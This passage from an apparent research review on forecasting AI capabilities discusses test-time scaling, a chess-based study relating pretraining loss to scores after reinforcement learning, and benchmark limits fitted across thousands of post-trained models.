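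Companies can also improve a model's performance by using more compute when it answers a question. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two kinds of this scaling. Suppose a model used at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem during training. In the first kind, letting it use a million tokens afterwards doesn't help. In the second, its answers keep improving as it uses many more tokens than it did in training. Tillman thinks companies began to master the second kind only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

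Outsiders don't know how much compute the company used per problem in training, so they can't easily tell whether a benchmark score at one compute budget is far below what the same model could do with more. Pretraining loss doesn't show the effect of extra compute per problem either, since it measures a single prediction for each token.

Private data is the hardest omission to judge. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older public web datasets are within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although the makers of one newer dataset claimed a factor of ten. Differences between public datasets therefore look small compared with the compute gap. No comparable evidence exists for companies' private data, especially the problems and solutions they buy for reinforcement learning.

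### From pretraining loss to the finished model

Pretraining results would still be useful if they predicted how well a model does after further training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as sequences of moves. They then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles for 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length. Their law for the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt is

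R = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL. For example, one model might score 30% at the reference amount and gain 5 points per tenfold increase, while another scores 40% and gains 8. The gap between them would then widen from 10 points to 13 after one tenfold increase.

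Models with lower pretraining loss consistently scored higher. The absolute rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 after a little reinforcement learning and 0.99 after the most. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. Reinforcement learning raised these scores much more than it raised the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. More pretraining often raised that chance more than reinforcement learning did.

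A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematics, showed the same pattern across 14 checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it looks because all the checkpoints came from one main run, so anything that improves steadily during pretraining would correlate with the final score. The experiment doesn't show whether the pattern holds between two models with the same loss but different training data, which is the comparison a forecaster usually faces with a closed model.

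*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses thousands of finished models from many developers. For each pretraining budget, it estimates the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. At 10^24 FLOPs, that score is an estimated 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

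On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to one period also worked for the next, with the share of models below the limit off by at most 2 percentage points. This test is lenient because it allows twice as many models as intended to exceed the limit, and the periods were only months apart. In mathematics, the limit kept rising at constant compute. Base models were already close to the limit on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, where post-training matters most.

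A forecaster can therefore reasonably guess a frontier model's knowledge from its pretraining compute, but will probably underestimate its reasoning. Loss alone does little to correct that underestimate. On the dense curve, going from the compute of Delphi's largest run to that of Grok 4 lowers the loss by only about 0.17 nats, and no open suite shows how much a reduction of that size improves performance after a company's reinforcement learning.

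Frontier AI companies can read Marin's results and copy whatever works, so their pretraining is probably at least as efficient as the best open recipe. Open models alone can't show how much more efficient it is, or whether the companies' advantage grows with scale.
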